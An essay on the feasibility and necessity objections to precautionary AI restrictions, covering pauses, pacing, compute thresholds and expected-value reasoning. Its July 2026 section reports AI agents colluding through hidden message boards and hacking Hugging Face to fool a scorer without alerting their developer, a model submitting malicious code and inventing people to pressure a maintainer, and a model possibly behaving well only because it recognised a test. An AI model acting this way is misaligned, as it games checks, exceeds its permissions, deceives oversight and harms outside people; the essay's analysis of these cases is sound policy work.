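# Objections to Precautionary Restrictions on AI Development: Feasibility and Necessity

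## What is being restricted, and what the two objections say

A precautionary restriction on AI limits its development before the harm it guards against has occurred or been shown to be likely. A government may impose one, several governments may agree to one by treaty, or a company may impose one on itself. Supporters worry that people could lose control of systems more capable than they are, or that attackers could use such systems to make biological weapons and cripple computer networks. Critics have been answering them for more than 25 years, mostly by arguing either that restrictions would not work or that they are unnecessary. Failing to separate these two objections causes a good deal of confusion.

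### How developers make a frontier model

Most recent proposals concern frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Such a model is a very large network of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across a vast collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. Engineers then measure how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and call the result pretraining loss. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem, a person or software scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.

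All this runs on thousands of specialised chips at once. The usual measure of a training run is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. The usual measure of a stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take ten thousand of them about four months, even with no idle time. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so compute alone does not determine capability.

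A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Some companies keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release an open-weight model by publishing the file, which anyone can then download and run. Nobody can recall the copies, so a restriction on open weights has to apply before publication.

The term "recursive self-improvement" recurs throughout the debate and means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at or above human level across a wide range of tasks), explains why it might take people by surprise. As long as human work is the bottleneck, halving the human share of the work can at most double the speed of development, which looks manageable. Cutting that share to one per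 cent could speed up development nearly a hundredfold.

### Kinds of restriction

Proposals differ in what they limit and when the limit takes effect. A pause, or moratorium, halts the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. Existing models would have stayed in use.

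Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Its most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the company has so far adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on improving the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Pacing is hard to separate from a pause, because a waiting period is a short pause in one activity, and a six-month halt followed by normal growth only lowers the average speed.

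A threshold ban forbids only models that exceed a stated amount of compute or a stated level of ability, and it need not have an end date. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Weng and colleagues considered outlawing AGI either permanently or until society had found a way to settle conflicts between human and machine values.

Under an approval scheme, a developer has to ask a regulator first, and the regulator decides case by case. Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested that a federal board review research projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. The timing of approval matters a great deal, because a rule that requires it only before release leaves a company free to train the model and use it in-house, including for research on its successor.

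Limits on chips act earliest, on the supply of computing power. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a drastic version by Berglas, who wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones. They also describe Branwen's more practical observation that progress in chips depends on a small number of expensive factories, which regulators could easily find. Because limits on chips act so early, they also restrict work unrelated to frontier AI.

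### Two separate claims

The feasibility objection is that a restriction could not be defined, enforced or sustained. Critics argue that it is hard to say which research is dangerous, to catch a company or government that cheats, and to hold an agreement together once one party sees an advantage in leaving. The necessity objection is that the danger is small, or that something other than a restriction will contain it. Critics argue, for example, that machines will have no motive to harm anyone, that competition will reward safe products, or that society will adapt as it did to earlier technologies.

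The feasibility and necessity objections are independent, since governments might be able to enforce a ban on something harmless and unable to stop something lethal. Berglas later gave up the idea of restricting chips because he no longer believed that anyone could do it effectively or prevent AGI by other means. He changed his mind only about feasibility. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that machines will lack an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. If he is right, there is less reason for a restriction, but that does not show whether one would work. In its strongest form, either objection would defeat the case for restricting AI by itself, so a supporter has to answer each separately.

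Many critics raise both objections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. The first reason bears mostly on feasibility, since it assumes that authoritarian states would not stop. The third bears on necessity. The second fits neither objection, because it concerns what a pause would give up. Amodei gives all three reasons while asking for legal limits on the speed of progress, so a person can raise these objections to one kind of restriction and support another.

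Some versions of the two objections conflict, since a critic can hardly argue both that a technology is inevitable and that it is impossible. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin described a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. But a widely read 2016 report from the AI100 project called superhuman robots probably impossible.

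A second clash concerns how long restrictions last. One critic maintains that nobody can stop AI, another that a pause would become a permanent ban. But a permanent ban would have to succeed in stopping the research. Both positions can hold only if restrictions bind some countries and not others, so that law-abiding developers stop for good while the work moves elsewhere. This worry is coherent, but narrower than the claim that AI cannot be stopped. The fear of lasting over-restriction has some history. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls a 2016 meeting with advisers to the British prime minister, who worried that AI would face premature and overly strict rules, as they thought genetically modified crops had in Europe.

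### The dispute since 2000

Both objections were circulating before anyone had built a system worth restricting. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy considered defensive shields but judged them at least as dangerous as the threat. The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

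Joy expected enforcement to be difficult. Verification, or checking that other parties comply, gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. In 1945 nuclear research had separated fairly well into civil and military uses, and atomic tests could be detected by their radioactivity, but the new technologies were entirely commercial. Joy thought verifying compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, with losses of privacy and trade secrets, and a code of ethics under which scientists would report violations even if they suffered for it. Joy also predicted that people would need only knowledge to use these technologies, not large facilities or rare materials. That has not so far been true of frontier AI, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which inspectors could count.

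Kurzweil (2000) raised the feasibility objection within months. In *Promise and Peril*, he replied that the developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. Joy had already heard the necessity objection over dinner from Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Asked about a future in which humans merge with robots, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

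Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, first published in December 2014, catalogued the proposals and rebuttals that had accumulated by then. They argued that anyone who recommends ignoring the risk must believe with confidence at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that people can do very little effective work on the problem yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. Only the third is close to the feasibility objection. The other three are reasons to think action is unnecessary.

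Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected all four. They answered the objection about remoteness by observing that experts disagreed too widely about dates for anyone to be confident in a near or distant one. They also noted that people think asteroid impacts worth studying, although even a high estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact every hundred thousand years puts the chance of one in the next century below 0.1 per cent. This is a good argument for research but a weaker one for restrictions, which impose a greater burden than research does. Sotala and Yampolskiy were more guarded about restrictions. They favoured regulation in general, largely because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes, but admitted that they did not know which form would work.

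Sotala and Yampolskiy did not consider relinquishment viable, because they could find no society that had permanently given up a general technology with as many uses as AGI. The writer Bill McKibben had offered several candidates. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s but was using them again by the Second World War, and that the pesticide DDT and the refrigerant gases known as CFCs had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably does not.

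Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, spent a chapter of *Human Compatible* on the reasons colleagues gave for not worrying. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) relates, the arguments Russell thought worst went into a section headed "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article drawn from the book, gives samples: calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and no machine has yet killed millions of people. More serious entries on the list, with Russell's replies, include these:

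- Superhuman AI is impossible. Russell found no evidence offered for this, and thought it odd to hear it from people whose field had always aimed at such machines.
- It is too far off to matter. The right time to start depends also on how long a solution takes, and nobody would wait until 2068 to deal with an asteroid due in 2069.
- People can always switch the machine off. A superintelligent system will have foreseen this, and it cannot achieve its objective if someone switches it off.
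- A culture of safety will take care of the problem. Such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, which is what the worriers are doing.

The argument from distance has weakened over time. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by 2026 models were writing most of the code at major AI companies.

All four entries are forms of the necessity objection. Under a separate heading, "Deflection", Russell responded in less depth to people who accept the risk but still argue for doing nothing, including those who say research is impossible to control. His main reply was that hardly anyone was proposing a ban, since the discussion was about how to design AI with the right objectives. Biology did offer a precedent for restraint. Researchers accepted a moratorium on some genetic experiments in the 1970s, and over fifty countries later prohibited heritable changes to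 the human genome. But Russell conceded that such changes are easy to identify and require specialised equipment in an area of medicine already under close oversight, and that nobody had yet come up with a plausible rule for curtailing AI research.

Until 2023, one could reply that hardly anyone wanted a ban. That year, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for a public and verifiable pause, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No pause followed, and the argument stayed mostly among specialists until September 2026. That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Then Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Amodei published a call for pacing. Leaders at OpenAI, Google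 and xAI agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Now that the heads of the leading companies concede the danger, feasibility is a larger part of the argument than it was when Russell wrote. Martin thinks that each company is unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what markets reward, and asks why the industry should set its own speed. Others think pacing is too timid. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without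 losing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, where the driver has to stop because slowing to 50 would not remove the danger.

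## The case for acting before harm occurs

People who want a treaty, a pause or a waiting period of a few months disagree about a great deal, but they rely on much the same argument for acting early:

1. The harm could be irreversible.
2. Safeguards take time to build.
3. Clear warning may come too late to build them.
4. Therefore action has to come before proof.

The first premise distinguishes loss of control from most other dangers of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) count wars, cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the risks, and think humanity could probably survive these. They do not expect humanity to recover from AI systems capable enough to take power permanently.

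The second premise concerns alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, even in untested situations. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the systems they build in the next stage will be safe. AI can do much of the alignment research, but the time available for it still matters.

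Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Car makers learn from crashes, but if Scher and colleagues are right, AI developers would get no warning of these problems from earlier, recoverable failures.

As it stands, this argument is too broad. People could have used it against genetically modified crops or the first particle accelerators, because it includes no standard for how likely the harm must be or how much people should give up to avoid it. Lawyers and economists have worked on both questions for decades, mostly in environmental disputes.

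### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle range from weak to strong. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a well-known weak version. It bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Few people object to this version, partly because it rules out only one excuse for inaction and leaves open which measures are worth their cost.

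The strong precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. As the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains, it also applies to threats that are neither serious nor irreversible. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that comes close to applying this principle to superintelligence. They called for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

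The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) rejects the strong form of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. The objection applies readily to AI. A government that halts development may prevent a catastrophe, but it also delays any medicines AI would have helped to find, and some patients will die in the meantime. Amodei lost his father to a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later.

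Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, answers that the strong form is useful as a rule about who must produce the evidence, because it requires firms to research the risks of what they make. Read this way, the principle no longer forbids everything. Carlsmith wants something similar for AI companies within a single country. Before work could go on, a company would have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and a neutral third party would have to certify it. But Carlsmith also warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or a near-complete consensus, since the world faces other dangers while it waits. Even when the burden of proof shifts, someone must still decide how much proof is enough, and Sunstein's point applies to that decision.

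### The value of keeping a choice open

A better reply to Sunstein is that a government can lift a restriction on AI if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but if it permits development and people lose control, it can no longer reverse its decision.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of this asymmetry. They considered whether to develop a tract of wild land now or later when development is permanent and the value of preservation is uncertain. In an invented example, a government can dam a valley today or wait ten years. The dam would be worth 3 units in the first decade and 20 afterwards. The intact valley would be worth nothing in the first decade and then either 0 or 30, with equal probability, depending on whether a plant that grows there yields a medicine.

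If nobody will learn anything about the plant, the government should build now. That yields 23, while building in ten years yields 20 and never building yields 15 on average. But suppose botanists will settle the question within the decade. Then the government can wait, build if the plant is useless (20) and preserve the valley if it is valuable (30), for an average of 25. Waiting now beats building. The gain from being able to act on the answer, 25 minus 20, is called the quasi-option value. In symbols, with D for the later value of development, P for the later value of preservation and E for an average over the possibilities, it is

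E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

This value favors waiting, but a large enough benefit from building immediately can outweigh it. If the dam were worth 6 in the first decade instead of 3, building at once would yield 26, which is more than waiting would yield.

Arrow and Fisher's result gives only limited support for restricting AI because, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*, it assumes that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Botanists can study a valley without flooding it, but it is less clear that people can learn how to control very capable AI without building some. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive anyone to a significant degree or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had too little to study. On this view, the best time to stop is after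 systems become informative but before they become dangerous, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

The other condition is that waiting must be reversible. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs may also be irreversible. Lifting a restriction does not bring back patients who died while it was in force, and a country that gave up its technical lead may not regain it.

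Some policies avoid most of this difficulty because they keep options open without committing to one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on AI's effects on jobs as examples, but says they are not enough.

### Weighing a restriction

Option value explains why irreversibility counts in favour of caution. To decide about a particular restriction, one also has to know whether it would work and what happens if it does not. A restriction is worthwhile if

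q × Δp × L > C + (1 − q) × F

where

- q is the probability that the restriction, once attempted, takes effect and holds
- Δp is the risk reduction, meaning the fall in the probability of catastrophe that a working restriction would bring, compared with not restricting
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens
- C is the cost of restricting, including the benefits people forgo
- F is the harm done by a failed attempt, for example if careful developers stop and careless ones overtake them.

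This is an expected-value calculation. Society incurs C whether or not the restriction succeeds. With probability q, it gets a risk reduction worth Δp × L, and with probability 1 − q, it gets no reduction and also suffers F. The formula treats success as all or nothing, but a smaller Δp can represent a partly effective restriction.

Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, the restriction itself a loss of 1, and a failed attempt at restriction a further 2. If the restriction has a 50% chance of holding and would cut the risk by 10 percentage points if it did, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.10 × 100 = 5 and the expected loss is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The restriction is therefore worthwhile by a margin of 3. The table gives the margin for other values.

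| Probability of holding (q) | Risk reduction: 1 point | 4 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.7 | −2.4 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.25 | −2.25 | −1.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | +3 | +8 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +7.8 | +16.8 |

Critics who say that China would cheat, or that nobody can define a dangerous model, are raising feasibility objections, which are arguments for a lower q and so for a higher row in the table. A lower q shrinks the expected benefit and makes the harm of failure more likely. In the example with a 10-point risk reduction, the restriction stops being worthwhile once q falls below 0.25.

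Necessity objections are arguments that Δp is small. A critic who thinks machines will have no motive to harm anyone is arguing for a lower Δp, further left in the table. So is one who thinks the danger is real but competition or gradual adaptation will deal with it, because Δp compares the restriction with what would happen otherwise. If the risk without a restriction is only 1 per cent, Δp cannot exceed one percentage point, and in this example even perfect enforcement would only break even. Amodei's complaint about a pause in 2023 is also about Δp, since delaying a catastrophe by six months prevents nothing if researchers have no use for the extra time.

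Some arguments concern the other terms. The claim that AI will cure diseases is about C, and the claim that a failed pause would give a dictatorship the lead is about F.

C and F can include losses on the same scale as human extinction, even when L counts all future generations. A longer wait for safe superintelligence, for example, may mean longer exposure to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which superintelligence might have helped to prevent. An enormous L is therefore not enough to justify a restriction merely because q and Δp are above zero.

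### Carlsmith on building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, has examined these trade-offs more thoroughly than most supporters of restriction. He calls the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint." He thinks safe development depends on this ability, progress on safety itself, and the ability to evaluate risk.

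Carlsmith begins with an idealised case in which a slowdown works perfectly and can end at any time, so q is 1 and the only harm to consider is delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both these deaths and that risk, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage points, if what matters is the survival of civilisation, or about 1 percentage point, if what matters is the lives of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve this yearly reduction for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

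The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose model Carlsmith discusses, is less willing to delay. Counting only the interests of people alive today, Bostrom concludes that a delay of more than a few years would rarely be worth it, even if the initial risk from superintelligence were 99 per cent. The case for delay depends on how fast research lowers the risk, so a high risk that research cannot lower gives no reason to wait. Carlsmith accepts this reasoning and criticises supporters who would restrict AI for a risk of 1 per cent or less without asking how quickly safety work was progressing. They disagree mainly over how much weight to give future generations and over the yearly death rate, which Bostrom sets at 2.5 per cent.

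The practical recommendation is to develop the ability to slow or stop AI development before deciding whether to use it. This again preserves option value, and it is easier to defend than an immediate halt because it commits nobody to stopping. A single developer can slow down by using up its lead over competitors or by dropping out of the race. Neither does much about the developers who carry on, so Carlsmith puts more hope in regulation, at least within one country. He favors applying the same checks at each new level of capability, with a real possibility that developers pass them, over one long pause followed by an unchanged race.

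Carlsmith is more doubtful about restraint between countries. Governments can count chips much more easily than they can detect research on better algorithms. An international body that approves new systems would need to see how they work, and a rival's spies might see it too. Still, he thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. People who dismiss international restraint may also misjudge the incentives. In his illustration, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have reason to rush too. But if it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so you may prefer to hold back as well. The probability that the rival rushes depends partly on what each side believes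 about the other, so a government that announces that restraint is hopeless can cause it to fail.

Carlsmith also takes F seriously. Enforcing restraint across the world might concentrate power in one project or one country, and a badly designed attempt might let authoritarian states catch up or provoke a political backlash without improving safety. He accepts that such costs could be reason enough to reject particular restrictions, even if a significant risk of misalignment remains. He still thinks critics who admit that some realistic futures require restraint should say what they would do in those futures, and he describes their present position as "our plan is to die".

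### The case for a long halt

Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, wrote the *International Agreement* paper. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until developers can proceed safely, potentially for decades. Limits on training compute and some research would enforce the halt, with inspections to check compliance.

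Scher and colleagues base their case on a pessimistic view of alignment. Training produces a model with billions of weights, and nobody can read a goal from them or write one into them. They take current failures as evidence that the field is not on track. Despite developers' efforts, users can still talk models into producing forbidden outputs, and models still cheat on tests and lie to users. If companies cannot solve these easier problems, there is little reason to expect them to solve the harder ones in time. This argument is suggestive but does not show that alignment will fail, since companies may tolerate defects in a chatbot that they would not accept in a more dangerous system.

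Scher and colleagues add that people can support a halt without sharing their pessimism. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable by that standard.

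The comparison supports a large Δp only if a halt would remove most of the 10 per cent, and it does not show that a halt would hold. In the worked example, a long halt that cuts the risk by 20 points but has a one-in-ten chance of holding scores −0.8, while a shorter slowdown that cuts it by 4 points and very probably holds scores +2.4. The numbers are invented, and assigning both options the same cost favours the long halt. Still, the example shows why agreeing about the danger does not settle how long a restriction should last. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, expects a halt of several decades to be very hard to sustain.

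Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they see no political will for it. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They also accept that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and open some paths to authoritarian rule. They still argue for preparing early because monitoring is likely to get harder as chips spread and more suppliers learn to make them. Governments that wait for stronger evidence may no longer be able to act on it.

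### Two incidents in July 2026

Carlsmith and Scher et al. wrote before the summer of 2026, when two incidents gave supporters of restriction something more concrete to cite. Both incidents began with tests of how well AI agents could hack.

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of exercises, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Perhaps a third of the exercises were impossible to solve by the required method, and agents that could not solve theirs began looking for ways to cheat. Some of them found a place to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there within a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool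 it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

The incident shows that agents can organise themselves without instruction, achieve together what none could alone, and keep doing things that they themselves describe as out of bounds. They were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in the incident shows that they wanted power or meant to hurt anyone. About 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also had to rely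 on AI agents to read most of the evidence, including agents built on one of the models involved in the attack.

The incident is mixed evidence on the third premise. Warning came before any catastrophe, which is some comfort to people who would rather wait and respond. But OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, yet this earlier sign did not prevent the attack in July. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. Researchers told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that better security would not be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

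The second incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to the company's model Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, so nothing had escaped. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means,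 but agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation, as it had often stated in its reasoning. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a fully simulated environment. With 16 such additions, it still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

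Six of the seven models in this follow-up frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it behaved better partly because it recognised that its alignment was being tested. That matters for any restriction that lasts until models pass a safety test, because a model that behaves well only when it notices the test would also pass.

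Neither incident shows how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity. The search found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, all during tests by the same outside partner, and none of similar or greater severity elsewhere. So serious cases appear to be rare at present. Anyone who thought that AI would act against outsiders only on a malicious person's orders should now raise their estimate of the danger. But nobody can calculate Δp from a few dozen test runs, and the incidents provide no evidence about q.

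### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the Hugging Face attack. He argues that the damage was small because the agents were not very capable, and that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that capabilities will keep growing much faster than safeguards. His other reason for slowing down supports that assumption. He writes that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors.

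The benefit he expects is fairly specific. Current models give researchers plenty to study, so an extra year or two before systems reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In September he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
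2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November Amodei described the minimum he thinks American legislation should contain. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host outside evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may improve AI, so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He thinks states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

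Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In the terms of the inequality, he expects pacing to be more likely to hold than a pause and to have fewer downsides, while still allowing enough time to reduce risk usefully. He does not quantify any of this, so a reader who expects alignment to be very hard can accept his reasons and still think pacing would reduce the risk too little.

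Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz supports the proposals on liability and state law but thinks that even the best practices Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy are far from adequate. Karpf is suspicious because Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares with talk of a $30 trillion market. Amodei himself says that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not lose their commercial position. Competitors therefore have reason to look closely at any limit he helps to write, though these commercial interests have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

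Anthropic has committed to the first step, but evaluators inside a company can only report how fast the company is moving. Apart from voluntary measures such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, the slowing would come from the second and third steps, which depend on competitors and governments agreeing. The feasibility objection therefore applies to pacing too.

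## Where to draw the line when progress is uncertain

A restriction has to set a limit on something measurable. One form of the feasibility objection is that nobody knows in advance which measurement will track danger, so any limit is likely to stop harmless work, miss dangerous work or go out of date. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time they know, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

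Collingridge concluded that people who decide before they know a technology's effects will often be wrong, so they should prefer decisions whose errors they can find quickly and correct easily. Critics often cite his dilemma as a reason not to regulate early, but his advice applies to building a technology as much as to forbidding it.

Russell conceded in 2019 that nobody had a plausible rule for curtailing AI research. Legislators and companies have since proposed several measures, but these can fail in two ways, each affecting a different term in the inequality. Governments and companies may be unable to agree on a definition, in which case the restriction never takes effect and q is low. They may also agree on a limit that measures the wrong thing, and then Δp is small because most of the danger can remain even if everyone complies.

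### Compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly drawn the line by training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers of such models must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Neither law stops a developer from exceeding its threshold, whereas Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

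Compute is a very practical measure because developers know roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until at least some of the training is done. But compute is only an input, and algorithmic progress keeps improving the abilities that a given amount of it can produce.

Suppose better methods cut the compute for a given capability by a factor of g each year. A model that takes T operations today will then take T/gᵗ operations in t years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated g at about six. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that the compute halves about every eight months, which makes g slightly less than three. The table shows how the compute would fall for a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

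| Years from now | Operations needed at a sixfold yearly gain | At a threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

After about 15 months at the sixfold rate, or about 25 months at the threefold rate, developers could make an equally capable model without crossing the EU threshold. After three years at the sixfold rate, 46 H100s could do in four months what 10,000 do in that time now, and inspectors would have a much harder time finding the run.

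A legislature could lower its threshold every year, but it would have to guess how fast. Yearly gains of threefold and sixfold differ by a factor of eight after three years. Lowering the threshold too slowly lets dangerous models through, while lowering it too fast soon brings university projects under the restrictions.

These figures are based on the assumption that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help large runs more. In an invented example, a new network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Someone who applied a frontier company's methods to a much smaller run might therefore gain much less than the company did.

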